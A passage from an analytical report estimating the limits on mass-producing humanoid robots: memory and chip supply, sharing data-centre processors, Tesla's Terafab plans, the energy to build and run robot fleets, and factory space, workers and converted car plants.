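The shortage may end before robots need much memory. In previous memory booms, high profits led manufacturers to overbuild, and prices collapsed within a year or two. In 1995 and 1996, for example, companies announced around 50 new factories, and prices fell by more than 60%. If the same happened after the AI boom, robot makers could find plenty of cheap memory. But Patel and colleagues expect the present boom to last longer than earlier ones, and Epoch AI expects the bottleneck in HBM to continue through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Past crashes have also made manufacturers cautious about building factories for demand that might not last, and robot makers today buy too little memory to persuade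 them to build.

### Sharing processors between robots

Several robots could also share one large processor in a data centre, sending it their camera images and receiving instructions back. This works best for robot models with two layers. A planning layer updates the plan a few times a second, and a smaller action layer turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The action layer has to run on the robot because even a brief network delay would disrupt it. The planning layer does most of the computing and can tolerate some delay, so it can run in the data centre.

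Companies disagree about whether to run the model on the robot. Figure runs its whole model there, while Physical Intelligence runs a 5-billion-parameter model on a separate data-centre processor.

Chiam, Fong and Shan tested how many robots could share an Nvidia B300, a data-centre processor with about 14 times the computing power of a Thor. They used DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter Nvidia model that generates a short video of what should happen next and derives the robot's movements from it. Each run of the model provides 1.6 seconds of movement, and the robot stalls if the next instructions take longer than that to arrive.

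The B300 handled one request at a time, so each additional robot lengthened the queue. With seven robots, the most it could support, 99% of requests took no more than 1.16 seconds and no instructions arrived too late. The researchers got this speed by having the model generate its video in a single step, without the retraining that Nvidia uses for that shortcut. They didn't check how well a robot would perform its tasks, so a usable version might support fewer robots.

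They also calculated how many robots must share a B300 before sharing uses less silicon than putting a Thor in each robot. The break-even point is about seven robots for processor wafers and about five for memory. By this count, a B300 that serves seven robots saves no processor wafers but reduces the memory needed by a bit under 30%.

The memory saving depends on how much ordinary DRAM each gigabyte of HBM displaces. A B300 has 288 GB of HBM. If the ratio is three to one, making that HBM takes as much wafer area as making 864 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 6.75 Thors. The crossover for memory would then also be close to seven, with almost no saving. Robots would still need some memory and a small processor of their own to run the action layer and handle camera images.

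Seven robots sharing a B300 clearly gain computing power. Each gets about a seventh of the chip, equivalent to two Thors, for roughly the same number of wafers. A robot couldn't carry a B300 itself, because the chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kW, more than most humanoids use in total, and needs liquid cooling.

If each B300 served seven robots, the reference fleet of 300 million would need about 43 million B300s, containing 12.3 exabytes of HBM. Figures from Chiam, Xie and Wang imply world HBM demand of about 4.3 exabytes in 2026, so the fleet would need nearly three years' worth at that rate. For each 100 million robots, data centres would need 14 million more processors, with almost as much HBM as the whole AI industry is buying this year. Sharing processors would therefore shift the robots' demand for memory to HBM, where supply is tightest.

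The fleet might manage with far fewer than 43 million processors. Robots that work eight hours a day don't all need a processor at once, so three shifts of robots could in principle share one. But robots in one region will mostly work at similar times, so the saving would be smaller than threefold. A different kind of model could reduce the number further. DreamZero uses the B300's full computing power for a single robot, so handling several requests together doesn't save any time. Models that output movements directly, without generating video, leave much of the processor idle, so it can handle many robots together in little more time than it needs for one. But those models are also the easiest to run on a robot's own computer.

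Network delay limits where robots can share processors. The test assumed that a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from the robot to the processor and back, which means they are on or near the same site. Distance alone isn't a serious obstacle, since the slowest 1% of requests took at least 1.16 seconds and most connections within a continent would add less than 0.1 seconds. Interruptions are more dangerous because when a robot walks from one wireless access point to another, the connection can drop for long enough to use up the remaining time. Chiam and colleagues therefore want every robot to have simple controls that take over when the network fails. They rule out sharing where connections are poor, which would exclude many farms, mines and building sites.

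### Terafab

Tesla and SpaceX plan to make their own chips at a Texas complex called Terafab. According to its website, Terafab is meant to make processors and memory and package them together under one roof, and the project's vision includes a billion Optimus robots. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, presented the project in March 2026 as a response to slow growth at existing chipmakers.

*Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* (Carlson and Grush, 2026) reports that the factory is to make one type of chip for cars, robotaxis and Optimus, and another for computing in space. Musk expected SpaceX's AI subsidiary, xAI, to use the vast majority of the chips. Construction Dive reports that only about 20% of output is for use on Earth.

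The governor of Texas said the first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The total could reach $119 billion if later phases go ahead, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). The table combines the schedule from Jon Peddie Research with the production targets in SiliconANGLE (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*.

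| Stage | Planned date | Planned output |
|---|---|---|
| Research factory at Tesla's Austin site | late 2026 or early 2027 | small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip |
| First chips from the main site in Grimes County | late 2027 | Tesla's AI6 chip and a chip for space |
| Volume production | 2028 | 100,000 wafers a month to begin with |
| Full scale | after 2032 | one million wafers a month |

Terafab has told equipment makers informally that about 700,000 of the million monthly wafers would be for memory and just over 300,000 for processors. At 300,000 a month, processors would take 3.6 million wafers a year, almost as many as the world made at 3 and 5 nm in 2025. With 100 dies of 400 mm² per wafer, that would yield 360 million processors a year, enough for 360 million robots with one each or 180 million with two. If only a fifth of the chips were for use on Earth, there would be enough for 36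 to 72 million robots, before subtracting the chips used in Tesla's cars.

If Terafab made only DRAM, its memory target would roughly match Samsung's present DRAM capacity. Samsung makes about a third of the world's supply, so Terafab would produce 13 to 16 exabytes a year. The reference output of robots needs 12.8 exabytes, which Terafab could supply if all its memory went to robots. If a fifth did, it could equip only 20 to 25 million robots a year with 128 GB each.

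None of this volume capacity exists yet. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reports a target of volume production in the second half of 2028, on a timeline described as "highly aspirational". Morgan Stanley doesn't expect any chips before the middle of that year, even with the fastest possible construction. *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand. Tesla has missed several dates for Optimus and its self-driving software, and neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run an advanced chip factory before.

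The budget is also small for the target. The Next Web (2026) estimates that making a million wafers a month would take dozens of facilities the size of the first phase. At $16.8 billion each, these would cost several times the $119 billion mentioned so far. EMSNow reports a SEMI forecast that existing memory makers will spend $57 billion on equipment for 300 mm wafers in 2027, while their capacity rises by only 100,000 wafers a month, from 4.1 to 4.2 million. A new factory should get more wafers for each dollar, since some of that money will go on upgrading old lines, but Terafab's memory target alone is seven times the forecast increase.

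## Energy to make and run the robots

Energy is unlikely to limit how many robots the world can build. Making 100 million reference robots a year would take between 0.1 and 0.4% of the electricity the world generates. Running the reference fleet of 300 million would take between 0.6 and 3.5%, depending mostly on how many hours a day the robots work. Supplying enough power locally is harder, because smelters, chip factories and data centres each need a lot of it at a single site.

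### The energy in one robot

A robot's embodied energy is all the energy used to make it, from mining the ore to final assembly. Some of it is electricity and some is heat from burning coal, gas or oil. Adding the two directly would be misleading, because power stations burn more than one unit of fuel for each unit of electricity they deliver. Life-cycle studies therefore convert everything to primary energy, which includes the fuel burnt at the power station. *Life Cycle Energy and Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Assessments of Automotive Material Substitution* (Geyer and Wessling, 2024), a data set prepared for the steel industry, gives 2.43 units of primary energy per unit of electricity in China and 2.03 in the United States.

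The conversion matters most for aluminium. Making a kilogram from ore takes about 70 megajoules, or 19 kWh, according to the World Economic Forum. The International Aluminium Institute's *Life Cycle Inventory Data and Environmental Metrics for the Primary Aluminium Industry* (2022) reports that refining ore into a kilogram of aluminium oxide takes about 2.9 kWh, nearly all of it heat. A kilogram of aluminium requires about 1.9 kg of oxide, so refining accounts for 5.5 kWh. Most of the other 14 kWh is electricity for the smelter. More than half of that electricity came from coal in 2019, which is the main reason Geyer and Wessling's primary energy figure is much higher, at 53 kWh per kilogram. Recycled aluminium takes 2.3 kWh.

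Battery cells usually take even more energy to make than aluminium. *Comparative life cycle assessment of lithium-ion, sodium-ion and solid-state* (2024) gives 296 to 624 kWh of primary energy per kilowatt-hour of lithium-ion cells. *Future energy demand for automotive and stationary lithium- and sodium-ion battery production* (Ihlbrock, Sehnal and colleagues, 2025) gives about 300 kWh for iron phosphate cells and nearly twice that for a common nickel-rich type. The second study uses a production model from the same research group, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies. The cell factory itself uses only 25 to 36 kWh per kilowatt-hour of cells, about half electricity and half gas. Most of the rest goes into materials, especially synthetic graphite, which producers heat above 3,000 °C for several weeks.

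The car-industry data don't cover magnets, chips or precision gears, so the estimates for these are rougher:

- **Magnets.** The low and high cases assume 55 and 140 kWh of primary energy per kilogram.
- **Chips.** A 300 mm wafer is assumed to take 1,000 to 2,000 kWh of electricity, and a 200 mm wafer 300 to 600 kWh. One large wafer yields 100 robot processors but only enough memory for 12 to 15 robots, so the memory takes several times as much energy as the processor.
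- **Gears.** A grinding machine that draws 5 kW and finishes seven wave generators a day uses 17 kWh on each. A robot with twelve strain wave gears would need about 210 kWh of electricity for this step alone. Forming the parts instead would avoid most of it.

Geyer and Wessling's figures for final assembly add up to about 3,300 kWh of primary energy per car, mostly for painting the car and heating the building. Scaled by weight, that is about 150 kWh per robot. The high case doubles this to allow for testing and calibration.

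The low case in the table assumes formed gears and recycled steel and aluminium. The high case assumes that all the steel and aluminium comes from ore and that factories grind the gears.

| Part of the robot | Electricity, low (kWh) | Electricity, high (kWh) | Primary energy, low (kWh) | Primary energy, high (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, 20 kg | 10 | 290 | 120 | 1,130 |
| Steel, 20 kg | 20 | 20 | 90 | 180 |
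| Copper, 6 kg | 10 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| Magnets, 3 kg | 30 | 90 | 170 | 420 |
| Battery cells, 2.5 kWh | 150 | 320 | 740 | 1,560 |
| Plastics and other parts, about 10 kg | 10 | 20 | 190 | 390 |
| Chips | 100 | 240 | 250 | 570 |
| Gear grinding | 0 | 210 | 0 | 500 |
| Assembly and testing | 20 | 40 | 150 | 310 |
| **Total** | **350** | **1,240** | **1,770** | **5,170** |

The electricity columns are less certain than the totals because they depend on the assumption that half the primary energy for magnets and cells goes into generating electricity. Apart from electricity, making each robot takes roughly 900 to 2,200 kWh of fuel, including the oil and gas that become plastic.

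The copper range comes from two estimates. Geyer and Wessling give about 10 kWh per kilogram for the mix of new and recycled copper that American buyers use. The energy figures in the International Copper Association's *Copper Environmental Profile* (2023), based on a survey covering 23% of world output, add up to about 18 kWh per kilogram. For steel, the World Steel Association's *Energy use in the steel industry* gives a 2024 average of 5.8 kWh per kilogram, so adding or removing 10 kg would change the total by only about 60 kWh.

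At the reference output, factories and their suppliers would use 35 to 124 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity a year. The world generated about 31,700 TWh in 2025, according to RethinkX's *How much electricity would a billion robots require* (2026). Total primary energy use would be 177 to 517 TWh a year, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's roughly 180,000 TWh. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) describes concerns about emissions from making robots as minimal at the present scale. Even at 6,000 times the humanoid output of 2025, this energy use would be a small share of the world's total.

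### Comparison with an electric car

As a check, the same data can be applied to an electric car that weighs nearly 1,800 kg, with 900 kg of steel, 200 kg of aluminium, 73 kg of copper, a 60 kWh battery and about 250 kg of plastic, rubber and glass. Making the car takes about 30,000 kWh of primary energy in the low case and 65,000 kWh in the high case, as much as making 13 to 17 robots.

Scaled down to 70 kg, the car's total is 1,200 to 2,600 kWh, compared with 1,770 to 5,170 kWh for the robot. Both machines carry about 35 watt-hours of battery capacity per kilogram of body weight, so the battery doesn't explain the difference. In the high case, chips, magnets and gear grinding account for more than half of it. Another quarter comes from aluminium, which makes up 29% of the robot's weight and 11% of the car's. These are some of the least certain figures in the estimate, so the robot's true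 total could be closer to the car's.

### A year of running

The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that a Unitree G1 working eight hours a day uses $82 of electricity a year, at $0.14 per kWh. That is 586 kWh, or an average of 0.2 kW during working hours if the robot works every day. At that rate, 300 million G1s would use 176 TWh a year. The reference robot weighs about twice as much as the G1, so if energy use rises in proportion to weight, 300 million reference robots working the same hours would need about 350 TWh.

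Todd assumes that robots work around the clock and draw 300 W. Each would then use about 2,630 kWh a year and the fleet 788 TWh. Robots would sometimes stop to charge or wait for work, but waiting takes energy too. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) notes that a humanoid, unlike a robot on wheels, uses energy to keep its balance even when idle. The onboard computer also keeps running. Chiam and colleagues put its draw at 40 to 130 W, and the upper figure is over 40% of Todd's 300 W.

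RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts rapid growth in solar power and robotics, uses a higher figure of 10 kWh a day per robot. A warehouse robot drawing 0.5 kW for 20 hours would use that much, so the figure is reasonable for hard physical work but probably too high for a fleet that includes household robots. Charger and battery losses would add perhaps a tenth to any of these estimates that count only the power the robot draws.

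| Use | Electricity a year | Share of world generation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Making 100 million robots | 35–124 TWh | 0.1–0.4% |
| Running 300 million, eight hours a day (Wood Mackenzie's G1) | 176 TWh | 0.6% |
| Running 300 million, 300 W day and night (Todd) | 788 TWh | 2.5% |
| Running 300 million, 10 kWh a day (RethinkX) | 1,095 TWh | 3.5% |
| Shared processors for 300 million, day and night | 590–680 TWh | 1.9–2.2% |
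| All data centres in 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.5% |

### Energy for shared computing

If seven robots share a data-centre processor that draws 1.2 to 1.4 kW, each robot's share is 170 to 200 W. Cooling and the rest of the server might add 30%, bringing each share to 220 to 260 W. Running these processors day and night for the whole fleet would take more electricity than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

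The robot itself would use less power. Chiam and colleagues expect the onboard computer's power use to fall to 20 or 30 W, just enough to handle camera images and the wireless link. Even so, a robot that draws 300 W on its own would account for 410 to 550 W in total. The extra power would be much smaller for models that let one processor handle many robots at once.

Training the models takes little energy by comparison. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* cites a robot model that took about 6,400 kWh to train, not counting the language model it started from. Two or three robots working around the clock use that much in a year. A training run a million times larger would take 6.4 TWh, less than 1% of what the fleet would use at Todd's rate.

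### When running overtakes manufacture

A fair comparison has to use primary energy for both. At the Chinese ratio of 2.43 units of primary energy per unit of electricity, a robot working eight hours a day at Wood Mackenzie's rate uses 1,420 kWh of primary energy a year, and one drawing 300 W continuously uses 6,390 kWh.

| Pattern of use | Time to match manufacture, low case | Time to match manufacture, high case |
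|---|---|---|
| Eight hours a day | 15 months | 44 months |
| 300 W day and night | 3 months | 10 months |

Almost any robot that works around the clock would therefore use most of its energy in running, with running accounting for 79 to 92% of the total over a three-year life. Manufacturing takes a larger share for lightly used robots with short lives. If a household replaced its robot after two years, making the robot could take nearly twice as much energy as running it. If the household kept it for seven years, running would account for 66 to 85% of the total.

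Wind and solar power burn no fuel, so if they supplied all the electricity, manufacture would account for a larger share of the robots' energy use, and the times in the table would be 60 to 75% longer. Replacing worn batteries would also increase that share. Making six nickel-rich replacement packs for a warehouse robot could take up to 9,400 kWh of primary energy over seven years, almost twice as much as making the original robot. Running the robot would still take over six times as much energy as making the packs.

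### Wood Mackenzie's forecasts

Wood Mackenzie writes that a billion humanoids in 2050 could use as much electricity as South Korea will generate in 2026. South Korea generates roughly 600 TWh a year, and a billion robots at the G1's rate would use 586 TWh, so the comparison is accurate for small robots that work eight hours a day. If each robot drew 300 W day and night, a billion would use 2,630 TWh a year, more than four times South Korea's output. At RethinkX's figure of 10 kWh a day per robot, they would use 3,650 TWh a year, about 30% more than all the solar power generated in 2025.

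Wood Mackenzie forecasts that robots of all kinds will use 363 TWh in 2035, with humanoids using only 6 TWh of this. With a little over 10 million humanoids in use, that is about 600 kWh each, which matches the G1 estimate. Industrial robots, mostly arms fixed to factory floors, will use the other 357 TWh. Wood Mackenzie estimates that 5 million industrial robots use 78 TWh today, or 15,600 kWh each. The forecast for 16 million in 2035 implies 22,300 kWh each, and the firm doesn't explain the increase in its announcement. At today's rate per robot, they would use 250 TWh.

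Judging by the firm's own figures, power supply is unlikely to hold back humanoids, although Robert Liew, one of its directors, calls power constraints a growing brake on robot adoption. Humanoids would use 6 TWh, which is 0.02% of present world generation. The price of electricity is no obstacle either. At Wood Mackenzie's price, a robot working day and night would use only about $370 worth a year, and the owner of a $20,000 machine could easily pay double.

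### New power stations, grids and chargers

If factories added 100 million robots a year and each drew 300 W around the clock, electricity demand would rise by 263 TWh every year. RethinkX, citing the energy research group Ember, reports that solar output grew by 30% in 2025, or about 640 TWh, and met three-quarters of the growth in world demand. Total demand therefore rose by around 850 TWh, and the robots would add about 30% to that growth. This is a substantial addition, but the power industry has at least as long to prepare for it as robot makers have to build their factories.

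Meeting the extra demand with solar power alone would take about 200 gigawatts (GW) of new panels a year, if each kilowatt of panels produces 1,300 kWh a year. Robots that work at night would also need stored electricity. Storing half of each day's use would take about 360 GWh of new batteries a year, more than the 250 GWh in the robots. Owners could reduce this storage requirement by charging spare packs at midday, and wind, hydro or nuclear power would reduce it further.

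Charging the robots is fairly easy because they are small and spread out. A household robot that uses 2.4 kWh a day can recharge overnight at about 0.3 kW from an ordinary socket. A warehouse with 1,000 robots, each drawing 0.5 kW for 20 hours a day, needs an average of about 420 kW, similar to a few fast car chargers. But if all the robots recharged in the same hour, demand would reach 2.5 MW, so the warehouse would have to stagger charging or pay for a much larger connection.

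Making the chargers would be a modest manufacturing job. Giving every new robot a 0.5 to 2.5 kW charger would require 50 to 250 GW of charging equipment a year. Carmakers already install roughly 150 GW a year, assuming each of the 22 million electric cars they build has a 7 kW charger. Transformers could take longer. The reference fleet would draw an average of 90 GW at Todd's rate. If peaks were twice the average, it would need the equivalent of 360,000 neighbourhood transformers of 500 kW each. Many buildings have enough spare capacity to avoid an upgrade, but utilities have recently waited two years or more for large transformers.

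In *Rise of the robots*, Liew expects the effects to be greatest where automation expands alongside other new uses of electricity. In South Korea's Honam region, for example, Wood Mackenzie forecasts that a planned cluster of chip factories and AI data centres could raise peak demand from 11.8 to 19.1 GW, while effective generating capacity reaches only 16.8 GW.

Making 2 million tonnes of aluminium a year from ore for the robots would take about 28 TWh of electricity, or 3.2 GW of continuous power, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Each year's 100 million robots would also add 22 to 26 GW of data centre demand for shared computing, compared with the average of 55 GW that all data centres drew in 2025. If utilities couldn't connect new data centres fast enough, robot makers would have to keep more of the computing on the robots, which would use less power but give each robot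 a less capable model.

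## Factory space, workers and converted car plants

Building 100 million robots a year could take anywhere from a ninth of the world's car-making capacity, if robots and cars are compared by weight, to twice the world's entire capacity, if they are compared by number of motors. Either way, floor space is easy to find, because robot assembly fits in ordinary industrial buildings. Getting a new production line to run at its full rate is harder, as Tesla is finding at its first large robot factory.

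Factories already make other complicated products in similar numbers. Todd's figure of 90 million cars a year is close to the world total for cars, vans and lorries combined. The world makes roughly 60 million motorcycles and 1.2 billion smartphones a year. Denain and Rivière count 33 million wheeled robots, mostly robot vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. Motorcycles are the closest match to humanoid robots in total weight. At about 120 kg each, 60 million motorcycles weigh 7.2 million tonnes, compared with 7 million tonnes for 100 million reference robots. But a motorcycle has one engine and one gearbox, while a humanoid has dozens of motors and 20 or more precision gearboxes.

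### Todd's estimate by weight

Todd arrives at a billion robots a year by supposing that car factories switch to making robots:

1. The world builds 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, which comes to 135 million tonnes.
2. Conversion loses half of that capacity, leaving 67.5 million tonnes.
3. At 80 kg per robot, the remaining capacity is enough for about 840 million robots, which Todd rounds to a billion.

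Todd thinks the switch could perhaps happen in under five years. The essay gives no source for the 50% loss. It may come from the online discussion of the essay, where Todd accepted a suggestion to halve the estimate because robots need more intensive processing. Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, a study of how AI could speed up physical production, refers readers to Todd's estimate.

The calculation counts the capacity to process two kilograms of car as the capacity to process one kilogram of robot, whatever the parts are. But most of a car's weight is easy to process. A press can shape a steel door panel in a few seconds, while a factory has to cut, harden, grind and inspect a wrist gear that weighs far less. The reference robot has only 20 kg of steel, and much of it is in parts like that gear.

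### Floor area

Denain and Rivière instead compare the two industries by floor area, using the example of RoboFab, the Oregon factory where Agility Robotics makes its Digit humanoid. Agility Robotics' *Announcing RoboFab, World's First Factory for Humanoid Robots* gives the factory's size as 70,000 square feet (6,500 m²) and its eventual capacity as more than 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume a true capacity of 60% of 10,000, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. They put car factories at about 0.1 cars per square foot.

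At that density, building 90 million cars takes 900 million square feet. The same space would produce about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

Tesla's plants roughly support the figure for cars. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists capacity for more than 550,000 cars a year at Fremont, California, where the factory covers about 5.3 million square feet. That is about 0.1 cars a year per square foot. The Texas plant's listed capacity had reached about 625,000 vehicles a year by the third quarter, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. AutoSpies' *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (2026) gives the plant over 10 million square feet of floor, or about 0.06 vehicles a year per square foot, but Tesla also makes battery cells there.

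The figure for robots is much less reliable, because no humanoid factory has yet run near full capacity. Denain and Rivière estimate that RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, or 0.002 to 0.007 per square foot. Low output at a factory with few orders is poor evidence of how much space a busy line needs, and a company's target isn't strong evidence either.

Two other companies have much more ambitious targets. 1X makes a home robot called NEO in a 58,000-square-foot factory in Hayward, California, according to Developments Today's *Humanoid robotics moves from demos toward factory output*. Walter's *First US Integrated Humanoid Robot Factory To Build 100,000 NEO Robots* reports that 1X aims to build 100,000 robots by 2027, though the company may not intend to build them all in one year or in that factory. In Texas, Tesla has applied to add 5.2 million square feet next to its car plant,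 on the site where it plans to eventually build 10 million robots a year. Some of the added space may be for other products.

| Factory and assumption | Floor area (square feet) | Robots a year | Robots per square foot | Floor area for 100 million robots a year (square feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFab, estimated output | 70,000 | 150–500 | 0.002–0.007 | 14–47 billion |
| RoboFab, 60% of target | 70,000 | 6,000 | 0.09 | 1.1 billion |
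| 1X Hayward, if it builds 100,000 a year | 58,000 | 100,000 | 1.7 | 58 million |
| Tesla Texas, if all the new space is for robots | 5.2 million | 10 million | 1.9 | 52 million |

The two company targets imply about 20 times as many robots per square foot as Denain and Rivière assume. To see which is more plausible, suppose a robot under construction takes up 100 square feet, including the workbench, parts shelves and a share of the aisle. At Denain and Rivière's 0.09 robots per square foot a year, each robot could spend about 40 days in the building. That seems far too long for mass production, since a car usually takes a day or two. At Tesla's target, each robot could spend less than two days there, which leaves little time to make parts on site. An output of 0.5 robots per square foot a year would allow about a week per robot, and the reference output would then need 200 million square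 feet.

Even 1.1 billion square feet isn't much for the whole world. It equals about 100 square kilometres, roughly the area of Paris, and the United States alone has well over 10 billion square feet of warehouses and factories. Many of these buildings might be suitable, because Agility Robotics describes assembling Digit "without heavy industrial machinery". Parts factories would need space too, but not an unusual amount. Strain wave gears might require half a million grinding machines, which would be much harder to buy than to house. At 150 square feet each, they would occupy about 75 million square feet.

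### Parts, motors and Tesla's own ratio

Final assembly is mostly fitting parts together, so the number of parts may be a better measure of the work involved than weight. A car has about 30,000 parts, counting every screw. Comparable counts for humanoids are hard to find, but if a robot has 5,000 to 10,000 parts, assembling one car takes as much work as assembling three to six robots. The world's car plants could then assemble 270 to 540 million robots a year.

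Counting motors gives a much lower estimate. A modern car has perhaps 40 small electric motors, for its windows, seats, wipers, pumps and fans. A humanoid needs 36 to 78, depending mostly on its hands, so the car industry's capacity is equivalent to 46 to 100 million robots a year. This probably understates how many robots car plants could assemble, because it ignores the other work that goes into a car. It is a fair comparison for the companies that supply the motors, although a window motor doesn't have to be nearly as precise as the motor in a robot's elbow.

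According to Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a line for 1 million robots a year will replace the Model S and Model X lines at Fremont. Those lines had a capacity of about 100,000 cars a year, so Tesla expects to build about ten robots in place of each car, close to Todd's ratio of 9.4. If Tesla succeeds, Todd's estimate will look much more plausible than the floor-area comparison suggests, at least for assembly.

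| Measure | Robots equivalent to one car | Robots a year from all car plants | Share of car plants needed for 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's plan for Fremont | 10 | 900 million | 11% |
| Weight (Todd) | 9.4 | 840 million | 12% |
| Number of parts | 3–6 | 270–540 million | 19–37% |
| Floor area (Denain and Rivière) | 0.9 | 80 million | 125% |
| Number of motors | 0.5–1.1 | 46–100 million | 100–220% |

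The parts count is probably the fairest measure of assembly work, although the number of parts in a robot is a guess. This measure suggests that the reference output would need about a fifth to a third of the world's car plants. None of these measures includes the factories that make precision gears.

### Workers

RoboFab's owner plans to employ more than 500 people there at full capacity, or about one for every 20 robots built in a year. At that ratio, building 100 million robots a year would require 5 million workers. If the factory's true capacity is 6,000 robots a year, as Denain and Rivière assume, they would require 8.3 million.

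Denain and Rivière's own estimate is much lower. They start with the 2,000 people needed to build a large Tesla factory and calculate that 20 such factories could make 10 million robots a year. Running a battery factory takes about as many people as building it, and running a car factory takes two to three times as many. That gives 40,000 to 120,000 workers for 10 million robots, or 0.4 to 1.2 million for the reference output. They acknowledge that RoboFab's planned staffing is above this range and expect larger factories to be more efficient. But with as many workers per square foot as RoboFab, factories making 10 million robots would employ nearly 800,000 people, more than six times the 120,000 at the top of their range.

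Tesla's Texas plant suggests that the range is too low. The plant employs roughly 20,000 people, ten times the number that Denain and Rivière give for building such a factory. At Denain and Rivière's density, the reference output would need about 110 plants of this size, with about 2.2 million workers. If robots need less floor space than Denain and Rivière assume, the number of workers might fall, but not in proportion, because a crowded line still needs people at each station.

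More than 10 million people worldwide work in vehicle and parts manufacturing, and at least as many work in electronics. Foxconn, which assembles most iPhones, employed around a million people at its peak. Two million robot assemblers would be a large workforce but not unprecedented, though suppliers might employ several times as many. Denain and Rivière point out that most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, so companies could train workers while the factories are being built.

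Robots that can do most physical work could take over much of the assembly. Even if they worked no faster and no longer than people, 5 million of them would be only 5% of one year's output.

### How many plants, and at what cost

The 110 million square feet needed to build 10 million robots a year is about the size of 11 plants like Tesla's in Texas, which has more than 10 million square feet of floor. Denain and Rivière write that it is about 20 plants, which would make each one 5.5 million square feet. They may have counted only the land the building covers and not its upper floors. For the reference output, the correction reduces the number of plants from 200 to 110.

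AutoSpies reports that the planned 5.2 million square feet of new space in Texas will cost $5 to 10 billion. At the same cost per square foot, 1.1 billion square feet would cost $1.1 to 2.1 trillion, about what one year's output of robots would sell for at $20,000 each. If Tesla's target of 10 million robots from the site is realistic, ten such sites would be enough and would cost $50 to 100 billion in total. An industry that could sell all its robots could afford either amount.

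### Building and refitting times

Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider 6 to 9 months a realistic minimum for a new robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, it takes two years or more. These times include installing and testing the equipment, which can take longer than constructing the building.

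In the United States, refitting a car assembly plant can take 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Conversion is less of an advantage in China, where putting up a new building takes about as long.

| Approach | Typical time before production starts |
|---|---|
| New factory, China, at best | 6–9 months |
| New factory, China, usual | 10–12 months |
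| Refitted car plant, United States | 6–10 months |
| New factory, most Western countries | 2 years or more |

Tesla's two robot factories broadly fit these estimates. At Fremont, the company stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May 2026 and planned a four-month conversion, which Electrek called "genuinely ambitious". Tesla announced on 21 October that production had started. In Texas, construction began in late March and builders had finished most of the steel frame by September, according to aerial video described in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026).

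At Fremont, Tesla removed the old car lines and installed new lines for robots in the same building. Robot makers have little use for some of a car plant's most expensive equipment, such as presses for body panels, welding stations that hold an entire car body, and long paint shops. They could keep the building, the power supply, the loading docks and the cranes, and might be able to reprogram some of the robot arms. They could also keep the workforce. Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and Model X lines to the robot programme, along with dozens more from the Model Y.

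Engine and gearbox plants already make gears, so they may be more valuable to robot makers than assembly plants. Many of their machines would be too large or too imprecise to make gears for a humanoid's wrist, but some could make gears for hips and knees.

### Objections to the car-plant comparison

One objection to converting car plants is that people will still want cars. A commenter on Todd's essay added that cars would become scarcer and more valuable as plants switched to robots. Todd replied that converting only half the plants would still allow about half a billion robots a year, so the order of magnitude would hardly change. That reply works for an estimate based on weight, but on the floor-area estimate, half the plants would produce only 40 million robots. Carmakers could start with idle plants, though, since they have built much more capacity than they use, especially in China.

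In a comment that Todd reproduces below the essay, a reader argues that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Large car plants depend on layers of suppliers, often clustered around them, and a shortage of a single part can stop the line. Converting the assembly plant does not convert those suppliers. Tesla's experience supports this objection. On Tesla's (2026) second-quarter investor call, Elon Musk said that electric cars could use existing suppliers for wheels, mirrors, glass and body panels, but that Optimus had no supply chain. Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. Musk expects Optimus to be the hardest product the company has tried to mass-produce.

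The same reader doubts that car-industry methods can achieve the necessary precision. The reader thinks the closest products to humanoids are surgical robots and the chambers of chipmaking machines, and that moving from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Those products cost millions of dollars, and specialists build them largely by hand. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that cars and humanoids share most of their basic components, including batteries, motors, sensors and chips, and that neither needs a clean room or exotic materials. Humanoids also don't need the giant casting presses that some carmakers use, the commenter says. The commenter is describing a basic robot for factory and construction work, which might be slower than a person and wear out after a year.

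Production since then supports the second view for simple robots. Unitree could not have shipped thousands of humanoids in half a year if specialists had to build each one by hand. The first reader also assumed 240 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, whereas current designs have between about 30 and 80. The evidence is less favourable for hands. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report by The Information that Optimus has fragile hands, that parts don't line up on the assembly line, and that suppliers can't maintain quality at volume.

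Calibration could also slow production, because each robot's joints and sensors have to give consistent readings of where its limbs are. At the reference output, if every robot spent a day in testing, 274,000 would be in test bays at any time. At 50 square feet each, the bays would cover 14 million square feet, just over 1% of Denain and Rivière's total. A week of testing would take 96 million square feet, nearly twice the space that the entire factory system would occupy at Tesla's planned density.

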